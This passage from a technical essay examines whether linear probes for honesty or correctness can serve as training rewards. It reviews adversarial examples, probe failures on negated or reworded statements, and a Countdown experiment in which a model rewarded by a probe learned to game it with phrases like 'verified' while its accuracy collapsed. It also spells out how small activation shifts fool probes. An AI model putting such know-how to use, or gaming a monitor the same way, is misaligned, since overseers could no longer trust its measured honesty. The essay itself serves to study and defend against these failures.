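Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the misleading images in a class of their own, which a developer could also try with probes. New images still fooled the digit network after 15 rounds. Retraining worked much better on the photograph network, where a single round cut the median confidence in misleading images from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspect it worked better there because the misleading images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, retraining a probe on its own mistakes should help most when those mistakes have something recognizable in common.

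The other remedy was to average the confidence of three networks with different architectures. The search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Testing the images on a network that took no part in the search was more useful. The researchers evolved images for one network trained on photographs, then showed them to a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network labeled about a third of them differently. This modestly supports using held-out probes, which might expose some of the errors that training exploits but would probably share many of them.

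### Recognizable pictures

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced far clearer images, in which a viewer can make out fur, balls or animal faces. The clarity depends on the regularizer. Without one, they got noise that seemed closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) call one such image, made to maximize a network's "bell pepper" output, a "rubbish example".

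Stronger regularizers give more natural pictures, and the most realistic ones come from using a second model that has learned what real images look like. But Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the regularizer. The KL penalty creates the same problem in language-model training. If a model keeps writing sensible answers while its honesty score rises, the penalty may be what keeps them sensible, and the probe might fail once the penalty is weaker.

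Networks can also learn to have more meaningful maxima. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the images in the data. Adversarial training instead minimizes

average over images x of [the largest loss at x + δ, over all small changes δ]

so the network has to classify each image correctly even after the most damaging small change. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared networks trained in these two ways. In the ordinary network, they could easily make two images that looked completely different but had nearly identical activations in its last layer before the output. In the adversarially trained one, matching another image's activations produced something that looked like that image. Maximizing a feature also gave recognizable patterns with no regularizer at all, and the same concept appeared from different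 starting images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar improvement from a cheaper version of the training.

Maximizing a concept's score therefore need not produce nonsense, but it is less clear how to get the same benefit for honesty. Engstrom and colleagues could choose changes that people barely notice, such as tiny shifts in pixel values, and be confident that the image still showed a dog. With sentences, a small change can turn a true statement into a lie, while a complete rewording may not affect its truth.

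A recognizable picture may also be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, fed optimized pictures back into a standard network and compared the activations with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized picture for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated things were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore reached the same high score largely through different intermediate activations. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimized pictures show almost anything while hardly changing its accuracy on photographs.

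They also proved that knowing a function's extremes reveals very little about the rest of it. Suppose a score depends on two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The formulas 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, so someone who knew only the extremes could not tell whether the score there was closer to the top or the bottom. Inferring the top of the scale from the middle is no safer, because many different scoring rules can agree on ordinary answers and disagree about which answer should score highest. A probe's accuracy on test data therefore doesn't settle whether the concept is still present when the score is at its maximum.

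### Maximal scores in text

The same experiment is harder with a language model, because text consists of discrete tokens, which a search cannot adjust gradually. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, managed it with Pythia-12B, an open model. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen unit, with a penalty for unnatural text set at eight different strengths.

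One unit responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Nearly every prompt that raised its activation above 5 contained such a phrase, though some were misspelled ("exmaple") and others piled several together ("ie example, if"). Many unrelated prompts also activated the unit below 5, so higher activations were a more reliable sign of these phrases. But the highest activations, around 10, came from garbled text that contained the word "example" without giving one. Another unit, in an earlier layer, responded to a mixture of technical words, numbered lists and the word "depending", and had no clear meaning even at its highest activations.

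Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ran a larger test on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Three people rated how clearly optimized prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature is supposed to represent. The great majority of prompts that activated a feature more strongly than anything in a large dataset were interpretable. This was true even for searches with no penalty for unnatural text, which usually produce gibberish, and adding a penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings.

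This is the best evidence that high scores in language models can keep their meaning, and it contrasts sharply with the early results on images. The evidence applies only partly to honesty, because the paper's examples are features for concrete things, such as Marvel films, magnets and the word "little". A rater can see at a glance whether a prompt mentions magnets, but can't check honesty that way. One of the raters was also an author, and the authors wrote the feature descriptions the raters used.

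### The geometry of a linear probe

The critics' worry has a simple geometric basis. A linear probe's threshold between "dishonest" and "honest" is where its score, s = w·h + b, equals 0. The quickest way to change the score is to move the activation h straight along w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest change that brings a linear classifier's score to the threshold:

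r = −(s/‖w‖²)·w, which has length |s|/‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the earlier two-number example, with w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), the score is 1.5 and ‖w‖ is about 2.24, so the smallest change has length 0.67. It moves h to (0.9, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 0. This is a large change, since h has a length of only 1.58.

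Real activations have thousands of entries, and the change can then be very small in proportion. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why. If each of n entries moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by

ε·m·n

Take an activation with 4,000 entries of typical size 1, and a probe whose weights are all 0.05 or −0.05. Suppose a dishonest answer scores −3, which the sigmoid turns into a 5% probability of honesty. Moving every entry by 0.015 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.015 × 0.05 × 4,000 = 3, to the 50% threshold. Moving every entry by 0.03, about 3% of its typical size, takes the score to +3, or 95%.

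Random changes are much less effective because they mostly cancel out. If each entry moved by 0.015 in a random direction, the score would typically change by only about 0.05. A probe can therefore withstand a lot of ordinary noise and still fail against a change chosen to raise its score. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

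Moving an activation along w is a mistake only if honesty doesn't move with it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, analyses the case where the classifier and the truth are both linear, and shows that adversarial examples exist when their directions differ enough. Suppose that honesty really does vary along some direction t, at an angle θ to w. Then w has a part at right angles to t, which makes up a share sin θ of its length. Moving only along that part raises the score without affecting honesty, and the distance to the threshold becomes

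|s| / (‖w‖·sin θ)

The table compares this route with the shortest one.

| Angle between the probe and honesty | Honesty gained per unit moved along w | Length of the route that leaves honesty unchanged, compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 5.8 times |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.0 times |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.2 times |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1.02 times |

At 30°, moving the activation along w still produces mostly real honesty. But in the 4,000-entry example, the change that raises the score without affecting honesty is only about 3% as long as the activation itself, and even at 10° it is only about 9%. A fairly accurate probe can therefore have false maxima nearby, and whether training reaches them depends on which change is easier to learn.

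This arithmetic is exact for changes to the activations, because the probe is linear. It doesn't carry over to changes to the text, which reach the probe through many non-linear layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply to their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, based on its finding that image networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that produce adversarial examples.

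### Truth probes on reworded statements

Probes also make mistakes on sentences that nobody has optimized. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. For example, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might misjudge "Paris is not in France".

Later work suggests that the failure depends on which layer the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. These layers may represent whether two terms such as Paris and France belong together, without yet accounting for the "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

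The size of the model may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. After training on statements of the form "x is larger than y", the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model classified 55% correctly, which is still close to guessing.

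The same re-examination also shows that truth probes can pick up more than wording. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of comparison and tested them on statements about Spanish-English translation, the probes for both models were 97% accurate. A classifier given only the words scored 49%. Training on a statement pattern together with its opposite seems to make it much harder for a probe to succeed by learning the pattern.

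Studies of paraphrase disagree more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines an "honesty direction" in five models. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in its training data, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words lowered it as much as restructuring the sentence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a signal for correct answers in Qwen2-7B fell only 7.2% from 0.998. However, its paraphrases only put a phrase such as "Simply put" or "To be precise" in front of the same answer, which is a much easier test than a new wording.

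A probe can also learn the wrong property when its training examples never separate that property from the right one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complies. For instance, if the model always gives the true answer in those examples, "true" and "about to be the model's answer" are the same label, and the probe may learn either. Its accuracy on similar data will look excellent either way. The paper recommends including deceptive contexts in the training data where labelled examples exist.

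Methods that use no labels can also reach a perfect score without finding the concept. Contrast-consistent search, a well-known unsupervised method, looks for a score that behaves like a probability of truth, in that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every question about animals, and does the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1, but the classifier has learned only to recognize questions about animals. In their experiments, unsupervised methods often found the most prominent feature in the activations instead of the model's knowledge.

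These failures occur on ordinary inputs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation-based lie detectors become much less accurate on models that have learned to hide their beliefs. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimized inputs can defeat harmfulness probes, although some probe designs are harder to defeat than others.

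### How much of activation space text can reach

The worst case in activation space is probably worse than anything a policy will find. If a frozen copy of the model processes the responses, the policy can choose only tokens, and the copy's fixed weights determine how each token changes thousands of entries at once. The harmful change in the 4,000-entry example requires a shift of 0.015 in every entry, each with the right sign, and there may be no text that produces it.

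Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap in image networks. They trained one kind of network on inputs with adversarial changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and it learned well. They then tried a penalty on the first layer's weights that is, in effect, calculated as if every unit received its own worst-case change at the same time. Even at a strength of 0.0025, a hundredth of the per-pixel limit, this penalty stopped the network from fitting its training data. A single input cannot do the most damage to every unit at once, so the penalty was based on much more damage than a real input could cause.

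Thompson and colleagues measured more directly how far text can move a language model's activations. They picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers in Pythia-12B, then compared optimized prompts with the passages that moved activations furthest along those directions, out of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The most extreme optimized prompts moved activations further than these passages did, but optimized prompts that were about as predictable as ordinary text did not.

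If honesty directions behave the same way, a policy whose score rises far beyond what ordinary text reaches should start to write nonsense. Goodfire's hallucination model did become incoherent when the company trained it for too long, although that could have had other causes.

The evidence for this reply is still thin. The prompts were only 12 tokens long, and the directions were random and stood for no concept. For the unit that responds to "for example", fairly natural optimized prompts did score 1 to 1.5 higher than ordinary text, on a scale that went up to about 10. The searches were also unreliable, with sixty runs on that unit ending at maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Reinforcement learning searches less efficiently than these methods because it gets no gradient from the probe, but it can try millions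 of much longer texts.

If a developer uses the probe's probability as the reward instead of its raw score, raising the score from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01 to the reward. This removes most of the incentive to search far beyond the probe's data, but it doesn't make a high probability trustworthy. The networks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments also output probabilities, and these exceeded 99% for images that no one could recognize.

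The reply is weakest against the failures on reworded statements, because a policy needs no unusual activations to exploit them. If a probe reads an early layer and scores false negated statements as true, "Paris is not in France" gets a high reward. The sentence is fluent, so the KL penalty may do little to discourage it. To learn how a probe will fail as a reward, a developer should therefore test it on many ordinary wordings of the same claims, as well as search for extreme scores.

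The reply also does not hold under direct pressure, which can change the activations without any text that would produce the change. In the 4,000-entry example, adding one fixed vector with entries of 0.015 or −0.015 to a layer's output would raise the honesty score of every answer by 3, including the dishonest ones.

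## Whether training moves a cause of the property or only a correlate

A vector that raises the honesty score of every answer, including the dishonest ones, produces a simple causal Goodhart effect. Training can have the same result if the probe detects something that merely accompanies honest or correct answers, such as writing style. Testing the probe's accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a reliable correlate can predict a property as well as a cause does.

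### Prediction and use

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why even an accurate probe may read information that the model doesn't use. Researchers fit the probe after the model has been trained, and they don't use the model's own task to do it. In some studies that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

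Deleting the information tests more directly whether the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech and removed the directions the probes found. Some properties that probes detected very accurately mattered little to the model's predictions. In an earlier experiment, however, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations with gradients from a probe for singular and plural subjects, and the model got better at choosing the matching verb. So some probes do find information that the model uses.

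Steering along the probe's direction tests the same thing. Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb the model, so researchers also test a random vector of the same length. If both vectors change the behaviour equally, the effect comes from the disturbance and not from the concept.

*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, a small project on five-digit addition, shows that a probe can predict a model's errors without giving much control over them. A linear probe separated the sums that a Qwen2.5 model got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 1.0, but steering along the probe's direction changed at most 9.8% of the answers. Pushing the last layer toward the correct digit changed all of them, but choosing that push requires already knowing the answer. The project's explanation is that the probe measures how difficult a sum is, so steering can make a hard sum score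 as easy without helping the model add.

### Gaming and improvement

Rewarding a correlate does not always fail. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, studied people who change their behaviour to satisfy a classifier, such as job applicants who know that an employer counts open-source contributions. The change counts as improvement if it raises the quality the employer cares about, and as gaming if it raises only the score. Which one happens depends on what causes what and on how difficult each change is.

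Their example carries over to a model and a probe. Let X be the care with which a model checks its work, Y the correctness of its answers and Z the probe's score, with

Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

The score is a consequence of correctness, so raising Z directly does nothing for Y. Suppose the model can change care by a and the score by c, and that the cost of doing so (for a model, roughly the amount of training required) is

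cost = ½·(p·a² + r·c²) + q·a·c, with p·r − q² = 1

Setting the derivatives of c − cost to zero gives c = p and a = −q. Correctness therefore changes by −q, however the score changes.

| q | How the two changes interact | Change in score | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Raising the score is easier when care rises too | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 0 | Neither affects the cost of the other | +1 | 0 |
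| 0.5 | Raising the score is harder when care rises too | +1.25 | −0.5 |

(The rows use p = 1.25, 1 and 1.25, with r = 1.) The same reward for the same non-causal measure can therefore improve the property, leave it unchanged or damage it. This formalizes Nanda's expectation that training will make whichever change is easier. It also helps explain how Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims with a probe reward while a similar reward failed badly on arithmetic.

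### A probe for correct arithmetic

The arithmetic study, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), is a Stanford course project. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on a puzzle called Countdown. The model receives three or four numbers and a target, and has to write an equation that reaches the target using each number exactly once. A short program scores each answer 1 if the equation is correct, 0.1 if it is wrong but readable, and 0 otherwise, so the researchers could compare the probe's score with the truth throughout training.

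The researchers started from a model that others had fine-tuned on worked examples, and ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the program's score as the reward. This outcome training raised the share of problems the model solved with its first answer from 29% to 55%. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations on the token that ends the model's written reasoning, just before it gives its answer. The probe predicted whether that answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.912 before outcome training and 0.982 after it. (The paper's results table gives 0.904 and 0.980.) A probe on randomly chosen tokens within the reasoning reached only 0.562.

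The signal also followed changes within a response. In 490 rollouts, the model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe for the start of each answer gave the correct equations an average score of 0.86 and the wrong replacements 0.15.

The probe was very useful as long as it was not used in training. When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. When they kept only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, 98% of the answers were correct. Choosing among 16 responses from a model three times as large gave a gain of 8.6 points.

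### The same probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next trained the model with the probe's estimated probability of correctness as its only reward. One run started from the outcome-trained model and the other from the earlier fine-tuned one. The checking program measured accuracy in both runs but did not affect training.

| Step | Outcome-trained start: probe | Outcome-trained start: checker | Fine-tuned start: probe | Fine-tuned start: checker |
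|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In a separate test of first answers, the model from the outcome-trained start solved 23.6% of problems and the one from the fine-tuned start solved 7.3%. The checker figure of 0.17 probably overstates how often the second model solves problems, because if 7.3% of answers earn 1 and all the others earn 0.1 for being readable, the average is 0.166.

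Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the lesson in terms of how much "gradient access" the policy has to the probe, but no gradient passed through the probe in either run, and indirect pressure was still enough to ruin the model. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because its strength was only 0.001. At that strength, under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of just 0.01 can multiply one response's probability relative to another's by about 22,000.

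The model could have become more accurate instead, since training on the checker's score from the same fine-tuned start, for the same number of steps, nearly doubled accuracy. The outcome-trained model solved more than half the problems but began with an average probe score of 0.45, while the models that learned to satisfy the probe scored 0.99. Even if solving problems and satisfying the probe had been equally easy to learn, satisfying the probe would have produced a higher reward.

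The Countdown experiment also differs from Goodfire's in the network used for scoring. The researchers read the probe from a frozen copy of the model, but they reloaded that copy from the latest checkpoint every round, so its weights followed the policy's. Goodfire's scoring network stayed the same throughout. The Countdown models could therefore have raised their scores by writing different text, by drifting to different activations, or both. Running the final responses through the original model and applying the probe there would separate these explanations. If the scores were still high, the text alone would be enough to produce misleadingly high scores.

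### The phrases that replaced the arithmetic

The text did change obviously. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of orderly reasoning in each response, including "let me", "step by step" and a group of words such as "verified" and "perfect". They compared 8,000 responses from the outcome-trained model with 8,000 from the model trained with the probe after fine-tuning.

| | Trained on the checker | Trained on the probe |
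|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of markers | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Responses with at least three markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

For instance, given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the probe-trained model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number exactly once but equals 84.

According to the researchers, the outcome-trained model tended to reason in an orderly style when it got the answer right, so the probe learned the style along with the correctness. Rewarding the probe's score then taught the model only the style. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the same mechanism with answer length. Informative answers are often both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then gives longer answers that are no better.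 Manheim and Garrabrant would class the Countdown result as a cobra effect, named after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In such cases, the reward makes it worthwhile to change another cause of the score, which the designer had not considered or which had hardly varied before.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in correctness (0.32² ≈ 0.10), far too little for a probe with an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must have relied on something more informative than these markers on the original responses. The drop to 0.03 is also partly arithmetic, because a style that appears in every response can't distinguish the good ones. In addition, the two correlations come from models with different training, not from one model followed over time. A stronger test would add the phrases to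 wrong answers, change nothing else, and see whether the score rises.

In the run from the outcome-trained start, the model learned to exploit the probe by writing many answers in one response, while in the other run it learned to commit to a single answer early. Both runs reached a score of 0.99, so the probe had at least two weaknesses, and a developer who fixed one might still have encountered the other.

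### Multiplying, selecting and subtracting

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the probe a smaller part in training. In one variant, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score, while a correct one could earn up to 1. The model did not collapse. It solved 61.1% of problems with its first answer, compared with 58.3% after ordinary outcome training, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 when the researchers counted one response per problem).

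In another variant, probe scores determined which rollouts the model learned from. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the update used only the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards from the checker. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again too close to 58.3% to count as a gain. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so the probe could change the model's style considerably even when it only selected examples.

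The safest design in the paper is one that the researchers proposed but did not run. The average that policy-gradient methods subtract from each reward serves as a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest subtracting the other responses' average probe score instead. If the baseline b does not depend on the response y, its average contribution to the update is

average of b·∇log π(y) = b·Σ ∇π(y) = b·∇(1) = 0

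because the probabilities always sum to 1. A bad probe would make training noisier, but the model would gain nothing from raising the score.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, had already tested a design of this kind on larger models. Their probe predicts how likely the model is to solve a problem. They sample two responses and use the activations from each to set the baseline for the other. With Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 when the other response's actual reward served as the baseline. They retrained the probe at every step, and its accuracy held steady. Nanda's worry that regular retraining could make a concept unreadable concerns probes whose scores a model is rewarded for changing, and this training did not reward that.

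The baseline b must not depend on the response y. When Choi and colleagues instead computed each response's baseline from its own activations, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. Subtracting a score computed from the response penalizes responses with high scores. A correct answer with a predicted success rate of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while an equally correct one with a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.7. Training then favours responses to which the probe assigns a low success rate.

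### Whether the rewarded direction became causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy report that, in their steering tests, the probe's direction had no causal effect on accuracy before the model learned from the probe, but partly controlled accuracy afterwards. They call this a signature of Goodhart's law inside the model. If this were true, optimizing a harmless correlate of a property could turn it into one of the property's causes.

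The researchers took about 97 partial responses, added either the probe's direction or a random one at the token that ends the reasoning, and let the model finish. In the table, "before" is the outcome-trained model, and "after" is the same model after further training with the probe.

| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | Difference | After: probe direction | After: random direction | Difference |
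|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | −7.2 | 25.3% | 21.1% | +4.1 |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | +2.1 | 25.3% | 17.0% | +8.3 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | −3.1 | 17.5% | 22.7% | −5.2 |

The claim depends on the difference of 8.3 points at strength 1. The standard error of a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n trials, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The standard error of the difference between 0.253 and 0.170, with 97 trials each, is about 0.058. Comparing the two directions response by response might reduce it somewhat. The gap of 0.083 is 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, positive or negative, about 15% of the time. The researchers tried three strengths, and the probability that at least one would show a positive gap this large by chance is about one in five.

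Most of the gap between the probe's direction and the random direction also comes from the random direction lowering the score. Without steering, the model solved 23.7% of the problems. Steering along the probe's direction raised this to 25.3%, a difference of one or two responses, while steering along the random direction lowered it to 17.0%. At strength 2, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

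Yeung and Ramaswamy judged the result by whether it fell outside the range of their earlier differences, −7 to +2 points. But that range comes from only three measurements, each with a standard error of about 7 points. They treated the earlier −7.2 as noise, and +8.3 is hardly larger in magnitude. The change at strength 1, from +2.1 to +8.3, is less than one standard error.

They also steered the trained model along another direction that predicts correctness but was not targeted by the reward, and found a difference of −1.5 points. This is a sensible control, but the two results differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. Reliably detecting a true effect of 8 points would take nearly 400 responses for each direction.

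The experiment therefore gives very little evidence that the reward made the direction causal. It also doesn't establish that the direction was inert beforehand, since the experiment could have missed a real effect of 10 points. The researchers intervened after the model had finished its reasoning, when it had perhaps already settled on an equation. If the direction represents something like a verdict on that equation, a more favourable verdict would not correct the arithmetic, even if the model uses the verdict for something else, such as deciding whether to try again. These limitations don't cast doubt on the collapse in accuracy, which is far too large to be noise, although it rests on a single run from each starting point.

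### Honesty and harmlessness

A developer who rewarded an honesty probe would have no exact checker. In the Countdown runs, the collapse was obvious because a program recorded the true accuracy at every step. Without that program, a developer would have seen a score climbing smoothly to 0.99 and responses that looked more careful than before. The variants that avoided the collapse don't carry over directly, because both took their reward from the checker, and a baseline is useful only when there is another reward to subtract it from. The developer could choose among finished responses without a checker, but would need one to confirm that the choice helps.

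Harmlessness is the easier case, for the same reason as toxicity. Multiplying a judge's verdict on the text by a probe's score would cap the reward for any response the judge labels harmful. But if the judge misses one harmful response in ten, the missed responses can still receive the full reward if they score well on the probe, and training will then favour them.

Researchers already know some of the correlates of honesty that current probes detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes on datasets where the false answer, rather than the true one, has a feature that usually accompanies truth. In one dataset, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". Another dataset uses a series of wrongly answered examples to make the false answer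 the more likely continuation. Each probe failed at least one of the paper's three tests. A model trained on such a probe's score could raise it by following instructions more closely or writing more predictable text, without becoming more honest.

Deception probes have similar problems. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to models, found that an established set of these probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation as deceptive. A reward based on such a probe would discourage sarcasm along with deception.

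*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. It concludes that the probes capture the intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie. But the same pattern could appear if the probes mainly detect the instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* supports this second interpretation. Its probes for honest and deceptive instructions could distinguish the two even when applied to inserted text that stated nothing true or false, and they did not consistently give higher scores to the model's actual lies. If a probe detects the instruction, then rewarding its score on ordinary prompts, which contain no such instruction, could change the model's behavior in almost any direction.

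### Matched examples and causal directions

The natural remedy is to train the probe on examples that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggested rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral style, but did not test this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a simple linear probe trained on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, passed all three tests and separated truth from falsehood best overall.

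*Telling FIBS* describes a way to get closely matched examples from a model's own behaviour. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question ten times and keep it only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint toward a different answer and sample up to 16 responses to the hinted prompt. Some responses keep the original answer and others follow the hint, which gives pairs of honest and deceptive responses to an identical prompt. The researchers evaluated their probes on between 197 and 601 such questions per model. The same pairs could also be used to train a probe, which could not separate them by subject or instruction.

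Matching removes only the correlates that someone has thought of. A Countdown probe trained on solutions in matched prose might still have favoured responses with many answers, or with just one. A policy samples so many responses that it has a good chance of finding any correlate that remains. Passing the stress tests shows that a probe detects lies better, but a developer would still have to train a model against the probe to learn how it behaves as a reward.

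Another approach is to choose directions by intervention, so that the probe reads something the model is known to use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They copied parts of the activations from one prompt into another to find the parts that changed the answer as the task's known solution predicts. They then tried to predict the model's errors in three ways: with an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt, with a probe on the causal parts, and by transplanting the causal parts into other prompts to see whether they still produced the expected answer.

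| Task and change | Ordinary probe | Probe on causal parts | Transplant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (no change) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Same task, with lira instead of dollars | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Which name is not repeated? (no change) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Same task, with names in another language | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge, with different option labels | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

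The figures are AUROCs. On the price task, the two probes were equally accurate until the prompts changed, so no one could have told from ordinary test data which was more robust. This matters when a probe is used as a reward, because training also changes the distribution of responses. But changing a currency symbol is a much milder shift than optimization, which searches for responses that mislead the probe. Huang and colleagues also did not use their features as a reward.

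The method also works best when researchers know how the model solves the task. It offered no advantage on the general-knowledge questions with the different option labels, probably because those questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format. Honesty is closer to general knowledge than to comparing prices, since nobody can yet write down the steps a model takes to produce an honest answer.

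It may be possible to use interventions without such a theory. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies individual activations from a response with written reasoning into a run where the model answers immediately. The copied activation recovers the correct answer 17% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then train a linear probe to predict which activations will do so. A developer could similarly label activations by whether copying them makes an answer honest, if someone can tell when the answer is honest. The labels would identify causes of honest answers, but a probe trained on them could still learn a correlate that predicts the labels.

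Miller and colleagues proved that reliably designing classifiers that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because any procedure for the first could be used to do the second. A developer can still get improvement from a correlate by luck, when the honest change happens to be the easier one to learn. To rely on that in advance, the developer would need to know what makes the model's answers honest, or at least have a trustworthy way to check them.

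## What decides whether lie-detector training produces honest models

Developers can often reliably check a few thousand answers but not all of them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector could make up for having so few checks. Some of their models became more honest than before training, while others lied in over 85% of their answers. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, how freely the model could search for better-rewarded answers, and how strong the KL penalty was.

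### Labelling with a lie detector

The researchers, at the safety organization FAR, assume that a developer has two kinds of labeller. Plausible lies fool the cheap labellers, who then prefer them to the truth. The expensive labellers recognize and reject lies. The detector checks every answer, and any it flags goes to an expensive labeller.

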